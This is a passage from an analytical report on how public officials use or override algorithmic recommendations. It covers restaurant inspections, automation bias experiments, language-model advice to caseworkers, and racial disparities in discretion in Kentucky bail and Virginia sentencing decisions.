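Audit inspectors also get more feedback than the property officials did. An inspector who audits a firm finds out what it was hiding and can use this when choosing the next one, though he learns nothing about the firms he doesn't audit. The property officials moved from house to house without finding out what each was worth. That may be why more time in the job did not help them, but the audit inspectors were also more skilled from the start.

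Finally, even when an algorithm chooses which firm to audit, an inspector must carry out the audit, which can fail if he never starts it or makes little effort. A property valuation takes effect once the software has calculated it, and another agency sends the bill. An algorithm can therefore replace a property official's judgement more easily than an inspector's.

All four conditions favoured the officials in the audit experiment and the algorithm in the property experiment, so the two studies can't show which condition mattered most. A trial with restaurant inspectors helps to separate their effects. The inspectors had experience, saw the result of every visit and had to carry out the choices themselves, which favoured their judgement, but the good records and measurable target favoured the algorithm.

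### Restaurant inspectors and their other aims

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studied a city inspections department whose inspectors had to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only 40 per cent. An earlier version of the research, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. Most of the detailed figures come from a preliminary version, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022).

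For eight weeks in early 2016, the city drew up lists of restaurants from three rankings. Inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. A simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A more complex one used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and added reviews and other data from the website Yelp. The city mixed the highest-ranked restaurants from all three in random order and asked inspectors to work down the list. It told them that some names came from data, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

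The researchers weighted violations by severity, giving one point for a minor defect and five for a serious risk of food poisoning. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points, compared with 11.7 for those that only the simple algorithm had ranked highly and 11.8 for those that only the complex one had. Yet inspectors visited 58 per cent of their own choices and fewer than 30 per cent of each algorithm's. Across these three groups of restaurants, they found an average of about 8 points per visit. If the unvisited restaurants resembled the visited ones, inspectors would have raised that average to about 11, with the same number of visits, by going to all the algorithms' choices first.

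That assumption may be wrong, because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. They may have skipped a restaurant an algorithm chose because they knew it had a new kitchen, which would make the algorithms look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had favoured the restaurants an algorithm ranked highest, but this can't rule out choices based on private information. Jin and Lee found in Florida that the number of recorded violations depends partly on how strict the inspector is and whether he is new to the restaurant, so a ranking by past violations may partly identify restaurants with strict inspectors. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that experience and feedback don't give officials an advantage when simple records already predict well.

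Kim and colleagues conclude that inspectors overrode the lists partly to serve other organisational aims, without improving the results. Inspectors most often cited distance. Reducing travel was a legitimate aim, because the department encouraged them to group nearby visits, and spending less time on travel can leave more for inspections. Inspectors also had good reason to depart from a list in random order. Catching up on overdue inspections was legitimate too, because the department required two visits a year.

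Inspectors may have had legitimate aims when they overrode the algorithms, but their overrides did not clearly serve those aims. They often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they visited next. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had gone 181 days without an inspection, compared with 165 for the simple algorithm's choices and 153 for the complex one's, but these differences could be due to chance. Inspectors also did no better at finding serious violations or choosing popular restaurants, where more people might fall ill. They may have gained a little on several aims at once, or planned a whole day's route in a way that a comparison of single trips would miss. But some overrides seem to have come from rules of thumb, such as choosing older businesses, although the evidence for that tendency is only suggestive.

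Property officials in Dakar valued the same photographed property 31.5 per cent lower when researchers described the owner as retired, and 42 per cent of them disagreed that it was fair for a retired owner to pay the tax. Concern for pensioners is a respectable motive, but the officials' job was to estimate market value. An official who grants a private discount makes tax policy without authority, and another retired owner may be assessed by an official who grants none. If Senegal wants to spare pensioners, it can write an exemption for all of them into the tax code.

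A department can deal with distance similarly, by grouping the algorithm's choices into short routes before inspectors see them. Other aims are harder to put into a formula. If inspectors visit only restaurants with bad records, the rest may learn that nobody is checking, so the department may want some visits just to deter violations. One manager told Glaeser and colleagues that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, because they get busier and may fall behind on hygiene. An inspector who overrides the list for that reason is using knowledge that isn't in the data, and the department can check afterwards whether those visits found more violations. Boston's inspectors kept their discretion, but the city later dropped the data-based lists and went back to scheduling by required visits and complaints.

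## Deferring to the algorithm: automation bias among officials

Boston's inspectors passed over most of the restaurants flagged in the data. Critics of public algorithms more often worry about officials who accept every recommendation. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects, so agencies often leave the final decision to an official. Laws that require human review rely on officials not to approve everything, because the review would otherwise be no safeguard.

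### What a low override rate can mean

Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* cites a finding by Saura and Aragó that these officials agree with the algorithm 96.8 per cent of the time. Yet the algorithm's positive predictive value is only 18 per cent, so of every 100 people it flags as likely to reoffend, about 18 do.

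Officials who agree with a tool this often may be rubber-stamping its answers, but the agreement could have other causes. Suppose three officials each review 1,000 cases and each override a tool in 32 of them. The first would have reached the tool's answer in the other 968 cases without seeing it, so the tool has not influenced her decisions.

The second official would have disagreed with the tool in 150 cases if she had worked alone. She changes her mind in 118 of them because the tool has a better record than she does in such cases and nothing in the files contradicts it. Her reliance is justified, even if the tool later proves wrong in some of the 118.

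The third official also changes her mind in 118 cases, but she is showing automation bias, because each of those files contains clear evidence that the tool is wrong, like the hostel's letter in the benefit claim. All three officials have an override rate of 3.2 per cent.

To tell them apart, an agency would need to know what each official would have decided without the tool and what evidence the official had. RisCanvi's screen makes the first hard to find out, because officials see the system's assessment and then press one button to validate it or another to modify it, without first entering their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that this layout may encourage agreement, because officials start their thinking from the system's assessment.

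The bail trial in Dane County compared the judge's decisions with and without the tool's recommendations. She agreed with the recommendations almost as often when she couldn't see them, so seeing them did not cause most of the agreement.

RisCanvi's low positive predictive value doesn't settle the question either. If the system flagged 100 of 1,000 inmates, about 82 flags would be wrong, and about 50 of those would remain even if officials used all 32 of their overrides on them. If it flagged only 50, about 41 would be wrong and as few as nine might remain. In both cases, an outsider would still need to know whether officials could have spotted the remaining mistakes from the files.

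A high override rate does not prove that officials are vigilant, since most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city made matters worse by overriding the algorithm. An official who rejects good advice in one case can still accept bad advice in another.

### A score that contradicts the file

Experiments can test whether people follow a machine when other evidence contradicts it, because the researcher controls what evidence they see. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three such experiments in the Netherlands. Earlier studies of courts had mostly compared people who saw an algorithm's advice with people who saw none, so they couldn't show whether a human expert's advice would have had the same effect. They also gave people no separate evidence that contradicted the algorithm.

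Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, always had a good or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a poor one. Following the scores therefore meant dismissing a teacher with a better evaluation than that colleague's.

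Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based the scenario on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite her good record and reputation.

The first two experiments used members of the public, which is reasonable for this task because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

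| | Study 1, February 2020 | Study 2, March 2020 | Study 3, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 605 citizens | 904 citizens | 1,345 civil servants |
| Followed the score when an algorithm produced it | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Followed the score when experts produced it | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Dutch surname | not tested | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Followed the score against a teacher with a Moroccan surname | not tested | 12.3% | 5.0% |

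Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of their three studies, where automation bias means trusting a machine more than an equally qualified human when the same evidence contradicts both. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the experts, at rates of 11.1 and 10.5 per cent in the first two studies combined, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the experts.

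The citizen studies rule out a large preference for machines but not a small one, since the results are compatible with a true gap of up to about four percentage points. They also can't show whether participants were right to reject the score, because the scenario had no correct answer. A board member who believed the score was 95 per cent accurate had a good reason to follow it, yet almost nine in ten participants did not. Perhaps they doubted the claim, or thought a colleague's written account was better evidence.

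The second and third studies also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. For half of the participants, the teacher with the 4 had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

In the second study, participants followed the score against El Amrani in 12.3 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent for a teacher with a Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.042 on a test that considers only differences in the predicted direction and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. Most of the difference came from participants who thought experts had produced the scores. They followed the score in 12.9 per cent of cases for El Amrani and 6.2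 per cent for the teacher with the Dutch surname. Among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, the rates were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected algorithms to make selective adherence worse, because people might feel free to act on a prejudice when a seemingly neutral number supports it. The data don't support that, but they don't show that algorithms reduce selective adherence either, because the difference between the two sources of advice could be due to chance. Taken alone, the results for the algorithm are weak evidence that people use its advice selectively.

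Civil servants showed the reverse pattern. They followed the score less often against El Amrani than against the teacher with a Dutch surname, whether the score came from an algorithm or from experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to timing. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public algorithm. The scandal may have made them more wary of both algorithms and discrimination.

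Some of the data fit this explanation. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the group is small, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Civil servants may also have given answers they thought respectable, because a government-owned research programme had invited them to take part. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider this plausible but think a genuine reaction to the scandal is more likely. They can't say how long it would last.

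### Advice that fits professional judgement

An official's views about a case can come from experience as well as from stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers scenarios involving a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing in 2021. In each scenario, the offenders were fleeing and the officer had to choose between two places to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

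The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place most would choose. For the cash-machine robbery, most favoured the place near the motorway, because such robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system recommended the expected place to some officers and the other place to the rest. Some officers also received a short explanation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway.

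Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the system recommended the expected place. When it recommended the other place, trust averaged 4.7 without an explanation and 5.0 with one. The difference between expected and unexpected recommendations was statistically significant, but the effect of explanations was not. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

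Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They overstate this when they describe officers as trusting only advice that matches their own judgement. Even the unexpected recommendations scored above the midpoint of the scale, so officers seem to have found them less convincing without dismissing them. If an officer's experience has any value, it is also reasonable for her to place less trust in advice that contradicts it. The scenarios had no correct answers, so they could not show whether officers gave their experience too much weight.

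Officers who followed a recommendation for the place they expected might have gone there without it. The experiment included a group that received no recommendation, which could have helped to measure the system's influence. Selten and colleagues left that group out of the analysis because it didn't bear on the hypotheses they had registered in advance.

The results still suggest a limit to human review. An official who checks only the advice that surprises her will approve any error she would have made herself, such as the 50 shared errors in the earlier example of 1,000 benefit claims.

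Interviews with officials also suggest that outright deference is uncommon. In Snow's study *From satisficing to artificing*, frontline officials most often combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgement, while some avoided the tool and few deferred to it. Their use of the tool seemed to depend partly on whether they understood it, saw value in it and could modify it. However, interviews are worse at revealing deference than avoidance, because officials may not notice that they have stopped questioning a score.

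### Missing the largest errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used a task with known answers so they could measure whether people's changes to the advice made it more accurate. In autumn 2021, 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predicted how American high-school pupils had done in a national maths test. They predicted each pupil's percentile rank (the percentage of pupils who scored lower) from nine facts, such as the pupil's favourite subject and family background. More accurate predictions earned more money.

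For each of 20 pupils, participants received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected the recommendations so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were typically wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so in 63 per cent of cases, so they did not simply accept them. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles in this group and 17.4 in the group that had to accept the recommendations. Participants adjusted 64 per cent of the more accurate recommendations but only 60 per cent of those that were at least 26 percentiles out. When they adjusted these less accurate recommendations, they also made smaller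 changes, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake. This describes the result fairly, but automation bias is probably not the main cause. Participants treated large errors much the same whether the advice came from the model or from a person. They also had no information that the model lacked, and nobody told them during the task how accurate they had been. If a pupil with an ordinary profile did exceptionally well, both the model and the participant would have underestimated the result, and nothing in the profile would have warned the participant.

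One result does point to extra deference to the model. When participants adjusted a recommendation, they changed the model's by about 10.5 percentiles and the other person's by about 11.4, although the two recommendations were almost identical. The difference is statistically significant but small.

The child-protection screeners in Allegheny County, who were better at noticing wrong scores, could check them against the allegation and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only the facts that went into the algorithm will probably miss its worst errors, even if she is suspicious of it. Such a reviewer could satisfy a legal requirement for human involvement but have little chance of catching a mistake.

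Participants nevertheless wanted to keep control. They chose the model over the other person 66 per cent of the time when they could not change the recommendation, and seven percentage points more often when they could. Being able to change it also made them more confident in their predictions, even though those predictions were less accurate on average. Human review may therefore make an agency's system more acceptable without making it more accurate.

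### How reliance builds up

These experiments each lasted one session, so they could not show what happens to an official who has used a tool for a year. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, summarises his own experiments on repeated use. People came to rely more on AI systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them think a problem through. When a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

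Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make accepting the algorithm's output the sensible choice for the individual official, which could turn justified reliance into automation bias even in a careful person. The article is a short argument for policymakers and gives no effect sizes, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

Suppose a tool is wrong in one case out of 100 and a proper check takes ten minutes. An official who checks every case will spend about 17 hours for each error she finds. If her manager counts completed cases, she will soon stop checking, and for a while this will do little harm. Then a change in the law makes the tool wrong in one case out of ten. Finding an error would now take less than two hours, but she won't discover this because she no longer checks, and she will approve errors that the evidence in the files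 would have shown her.

Psychologists have documented automation bias most thoroughly in aviation and healthcare, where people work with reliable automation every day. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their participants were sceptical of algorithms partly because they had little experience of them performing well. If so, public officials could become more deferential as they get used to better systems.

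Evidence from courts and child-protection offices suggests that reliance can also decline. In the large western county, the effect of risk scores faded after the first months. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Virginia, where judges began to receive risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time.

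The type of advice may explain some of the difference. A direct answer saves work for an official, which gives her a reason to use the tool again. A judge who receives a risk score still has to choose a sentence, so the score saves her less work. This explanation is a guess, because the tools also differed in accuracy, the users differed in experience, and Spatola's subjects were not judges.

### When a different score barely changes the decision

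Lee and colleagues worked with a highly selective American university during its 2022 admissions round to test how much a score influences experienced staff. Admissions officers reviewed each application alongside a score from 1 to 10 based on the predicted chance of admission. Deliberately showing officers a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

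The models used the same method but were trained on slightly different past admissions rounds. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used for bail tools, they rated 0.87 and 0.88 in one of the tests. Yet they gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants (73 per cent). For these applicants, the experiment compares the effect of showing officers the higher of two equally defensible scores with the effect of showing them the lower.

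Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, mostly, it seems, because officers favoured the same applicants as the models for reasons that didn't depend on the displayed number. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised an applicant's chance of admission by just 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But admission was rare, so an effect of that size would still be substantial. Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.0 per cent got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher one. An increase of one percentage point from 4 per cent would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The trial is therefore good evidence that officers did not follow the scores mechanically, but it does not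 rule out an effect that would matter to a rejected applicant. There was no sign of a larger effect among the strongest applicants, who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

The small effect could mean that officers largely ignored the score, or that they took it seriously but saw little difference between, say, a 6 and a 7. Lee and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't say whether officers correct errors, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer and the trial did not test whether either model was fair.

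The university presented the score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and didn't use it to admit or reject anyone automatically. Officers could also read essays and recommendation letters. Bail judges in Kentucky and the mid-Atlantic city responded more strongly when the score came with a recommended action. Officials may find it easier to treat a score as one consideration among many when it doesn't come with an instruction.

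### Advice from a language model

These studies tested a fictional teacher score, a mock police system, a statistical model of test results and two admissions models, none of which was a language model. Controlled comparisons of professionals working with and without a language model have covered fields such as medicine and software engineering, but few have involved public officials.

Caseworkers can already use these models in ordinary work. A caseworker helping a client apply for food assistance may need to know whether a student's earnings count as income. She can check the policy manual, search the web or ask a chatbot. The chatbot answers directly in fluent prose, the type of assistance that Spatola links to growing reliance. It may also give reasons, and if a mistaken reason sounds plausible, she might not check the manual.

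To measure the effect, researchers can randomly vary whether the suggestion is right and record the caseworker's accuracy in each condition:

accuracy with the model = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Here p is the share of suggestions that are right, r is the caseworker's accuracy when the suggestion is right, and w is her accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose she gets 70 per cent of questions right alone, 90 per cent with a right suggestion and 50 per cent with a wrong one. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, her accuracy with its help will be 86 per cent, which is much better than the 70 per cent she gets alone but worse than the 90 per cent she would get by accepting every suggestion.

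She rejects a tenth of the right suggestions, which lowers her accuracy by nine percentage points, and she gets half of the questions wrong when the suggestion is wrong, which lowers it by another five. If a better model is right 98 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, her accuracy rises only to about 89 per cent. Almost all of her remaining errors then come from rejecting good advice, so a campaign against automation bias could make her less accurate.

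In practice, she may stop checking a model that is rarely wrong, which would raise r and lower w. Its remaining errors may also be harder to spot. A low w doesn't necessarily mean the advice misled her, because the model may fail on questions she would have got wrong anyway. If she would have been right on half of those questions without help, the wrong suggestions did not reduce her accuracy. Researchers therefore need to know how she does on the same questions when she works alone.

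### From vignettes to caseloads

In the Dutch citizen experiments, about 11 per cent of participants followed the algorithm, while RisCanvi's users in Catalonia agree with it in 96.8 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things. Every school-board scenario in the Dutch experiments contained evidence against the score, whereas the RisCanvi figure covers all cases, including those where nothing in the file contradicts the system. The gap between them is therefore not enough to conclude that people defer to algorithms more at work than in surveys.

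RisCanvi's users could be as independent as the Dutch citizens. If they rejected 89 per cent of the assessments that their files contradicted, as the Dutch citizens did with the algorithm's scores, 32 overrides in 1,000 cases would imply that about 36 files contradicted the system. If 200 files did, the same 32 overrides would mean that officials had accepted 168 assessments despite contrary evidence. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which is closer to the truth.

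There are still good reasons to expect officials to defer more at work than participants did in the experiments. The school-board participants saw the score and the written evaluation side by side in one table. An official may have to search a long file or phone someone to find the contradicting fact, and automation bias includes failing to look for it. Participants also had no backlog of cases and did not have to justify an override to anyone. People who reject a score when a survey shows them the evidence against it may not look for that evidence themselves at the end of a busy day.

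Experience and responsibility could make real officials less deferential. The admissions officers were assessing real applicants after application numbers had risen, and they still did not follow the scores mechanically. They were also trained to use their own judgement, and their office expected them to do so. New staff, or those whose managers treat the tool's answer as the correct one, might behave differently.

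The faulty scores in Allegheny County are better evidence about errors under working conditions, because the mistakes were real and screeners had their usual caseloads. Lee and colleagues note that screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. But the screeners also had the caller's allegation, while an official who receives only a rating and a button to confirm it has far less information.

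## Unequal use of discretion: who benefits when officials depart from the advice

An official who rejects a wrong score helps the person being scored. If officials do this more readily for some groups than for others, their decisions can be unequal even when people with the same score get the same recommendation.

Suppose DWP's software gives 100 claimants in group A and 100 in group B the same risk score, and recommends refusing all of them advances. Officials make exceptions and pay 45 people in group A and 30 in group B, so they refuse 55 from A and 70 from B. Both groups do better than if the software had decided alone, but the exceptions create a gap of 15 refusals between them.

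Whether the recommendation widened the gap also depends on what officials did before they had it. If they used to refuse 60 people from each group, the gap has grown from zero to 15. If they used to refuse 60 from A and 90 from B, it has halved from 30 to 15. Unequal exceptions at the same score show that officials produce more inequality than the software would alone, but they don't show that introducing the software increased inequality.

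Exceptions can also be correct when one group gets more of them than another. Perhaps 45 people in group A had a letter proving their address and only 30 in group B did. An agency can't rule this out without checking the reasons for the exceptions or how the cases turned out.

### How a recommendation changed bail in Kentucky

Lenient bail (release without having to post money) rose by 50 per cent after Kentucky's recommendation of June 2011, according to an earlier estimate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) lowers that figure to between 30 and 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

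Defendants with 13 points received the lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. But defendants just above the cut-off also had a "high risk" label, and more of them had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was already 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

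Some of those 6.2 points may have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often they already did so, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The difference in lenient bail there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to as little as 4.6 points. Since 16 per cent of defendants with a risk score of 14 got lenient bail, an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The figures from before the law are less precise than those from after it because they cover less than three months.

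Albright sets out her argument about shared blame as a model, in which a judge demands money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a judge weighs the blame she can expect if she releases a defendant without money bail against the burden on her of demanding money from someone who may then stay in jail because he can't pay. Say there is a 20 per cent chance of misconduct, for which she would suffer 10 units of blame, and a 50 per cent chance that money bail would keep him in jail, which would burden her by 3 units. Her expected blame is 2 and her expected burden is 1.5, so she demands money. If the legislature's recommendation to release him takes part of the blame, so that she would suffer only 7 units, her expected blame falls to 1.4 and she releases him, although his risk of misconduct is the same.

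Albright looked at defendants who faced a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. They were obviously low-risk, so the recommendation should have made no difference to them if it had only given judges information. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66 per cent. The recommendation therefore seems to have done more than inform judges, but not necessarily by sharing the blame. Judges may have seen the law as a statement of what the state wanted. They may also have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

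Evidence from Virginia supports the idea about blame more directly. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a risk score for sex offenders that the state introduced to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. Afterwards, sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent on average. Several judges told the researchers that a low score helped them defend a lenient sentence if the person later reoffended.

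### Who received the leniency

In an earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) also compared Black and white defendants, but the main text of the 2025 version leaves this comparison out. Before the law, about 31 per cent of white defendants and 30 per cent of Black defendants got lenient bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. After the law, at the scores that qualified for the recommendation, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score. At higher scores, where there was no recommendation, the two groups were about equally likely to get it.

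The recommendation helped both groups but widened the gap between them. If judges had followed it in every case, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the other 6 came from judges departing from the recommendation, in this case by demanding money from people whom the state wanted released without it.

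The remaining 3.3 points are not necessarily fair. The Kentucky recommendation was neutral only in that it treated people with equal scores equally, and leaving race out of a bail score, as with the child-protection scores, doesn't remove all bias. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a machine-learning model for bail in New York City that had no data on race. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A simpler model, based on a widely used bail tool, had a similar bias.

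A gap like the one in Kentucky can arise without any individual judge favouring white defendants. In a variation on the earlier example, the 200 flagged claimants live in two towns. The first town's office handles 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, and pays half of each group. The second handles 20 from A and 80 from B, and pays a quarter of each. Together they pay 45 people from A and 30 from B, as before, although each office treats its A and B claimants alike.

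Kentucky seems to have been mostly like this. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond differently to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of the state's counties, fewer than 5 per cent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 per cent are. Judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. The rate of lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points on average, but the rise was about 4 points smaller for a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher than another's. Stevenson found a similar pattern in an earlier study of the same law.

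Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political protection in racially mixed counties. This is plausible because Kentucky elects its judges, but it is a conjecture. The link between a judge's response to the recommendation and the share of Black defendants is not statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. City judges may have ignored the recommendation for another reason that happened to affect more Black defendants.

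The cause of the gap affects which remedy would work, though it makes little difference to a Black defendant who has to find the money. Training judges to treat their own defendants equally would do little to close a gap that comes mainly from differences between counties.

### Equal scores and unequal sentences in Virginia

In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same risk score, but the score doesn't seem to have widened the racial gap in sentences across the state. The state's courts began using the score in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation that those at low risk get an alternative to jail or prison. It was a simple statistical score that predicted poorly. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in their *Online Appendix*, rate its accuracy at 0.58 on the 0.5-to-1 scale used for bail tools. Their machine-learning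 model, which used more information, reached only 0.59, perhaps because people convicted of similar low-level offences are hard to tell apart.

Judges took some notice of the recommendation. In the 2019 paper, people who only just qualified for an alternative were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges used an alternative for fewer than half of the people for whom the state recommended one. That left plenty of room for unequal treatment, and the appendix measures how sentences differed between people with the same risk score:

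| Difference in sentence length | Black defendants | Women | Young defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same risk score | 27% longer | 17% shorter | 25% shorter |
| Also allowing for the guidelines' recommended sentence, the judge and a second risk prediction | 13% longer | 12% shorter | 23% shorter |

The percentages are converted from a logarithmic scale. The second risk prediction included race, so a real difference in reoffending between groups is unlikely to explain the remaining 13 per cent for Black defendants. Case details missing from the records could explain part of it.

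Unlike in Kentucky, the new system did not clearly cause this gap. Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the score was introduced, using offences without a score to account for other changes over time. They found no significant change in the racial gap, but the estimates in their 2019 paper were too imprecise to rule out that the score had lengthened Black defendants' sentences by 12 per cent relative to white defendants'.

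The racial gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the score. The Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal advocacy group, reports that Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than equivalent white defendants, and their sentences became 17 per cent longer. This result is less certain than a statewide one would be, because it covers only some of the state's courts. Stevenson and Doleac give two reasons for the wider gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average, so judges who relied on the scores treated them more harshly. Judges were also more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score.

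A second Virginia study, by Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University, examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges more often refused a recommended alternative when the low-risk offender was Black. Black offenders received alternatives 6 per cent less often than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were a month longer on average. The 2019 paper by Stevenson and Doleac, by contrast, found that race made no significant difference to whether low-risk defendants received alternatives. At the highest scores, however, Black defendants were about three percentage points less likely to get one.

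Ho also argues that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. Among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative, about 14 per cent reoffended when the judge agreed and almost 26 per cent when the judge chose incarceration. But the difference could partly reflect good judgement, because judges may have incarcerated the people who looked most likely to reoffend for reasons the score didn't cover. Stevenson and Doleac, who compared periods with and without the score, found no robust fall in reoffending.

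### When unequal treatment is deliberate

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants in Virginia had high risk scores, and judges' leniency only partly protected them. In the 2019 paper, people under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 per cent. If judges had always followed the recommendations, these increases would have been 15 points and 53 per cent.

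Stevenson and Doleac attribute this leniency to a long-standing view that young people are less to blame for their crimes. A judge who holds that view may accept a 19-year-old's risk score and still think prison is the wrong punishment. The leniency limited how far the courts could reduce crime by locking up those most likely to reoffend. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that strict adherence to the algorithm would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

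Leniency towards young defendants can be defended openly, and a legislature could write it into the guidelines so that it applied to all of them, much as Senegal could exempt pensioners from property tax. Nobody could defend a written rule that gave white defendants more exceptions than Black defendants with the same score. A useful way to separate mercy from favouritism is to ask whether a pattern of exceptions could be defended as a published rule, although this doesn't settle how much crime a court should accept in return for sparing young people.

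### Where officials have narrowed gaps

Discretion doesn't always favour the better-off group. Colorado's child-protection teams investigated fewer Hispanic and low-income children than the algorithm selected for investigation in a simulation. The Dutch civil servants were less willing to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname than when the teacher had a Dutch one.

Colorado's social workers may have behaved differently from Kentucky's judges because they decide as a group, whereas a Kentucky judge decides alone, within a few minutes, by phone. A colleague might question an exception that rests on a stereotype. But a group can share a prejudice too, and no study here randomly assigned cases to either a group or an individual, so the idea that discussion makes decisions more equal is a conjecture.

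The social workers also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include. This may have made their decisions more equal, but that is also conjecture, since callers can be prejudiced too.

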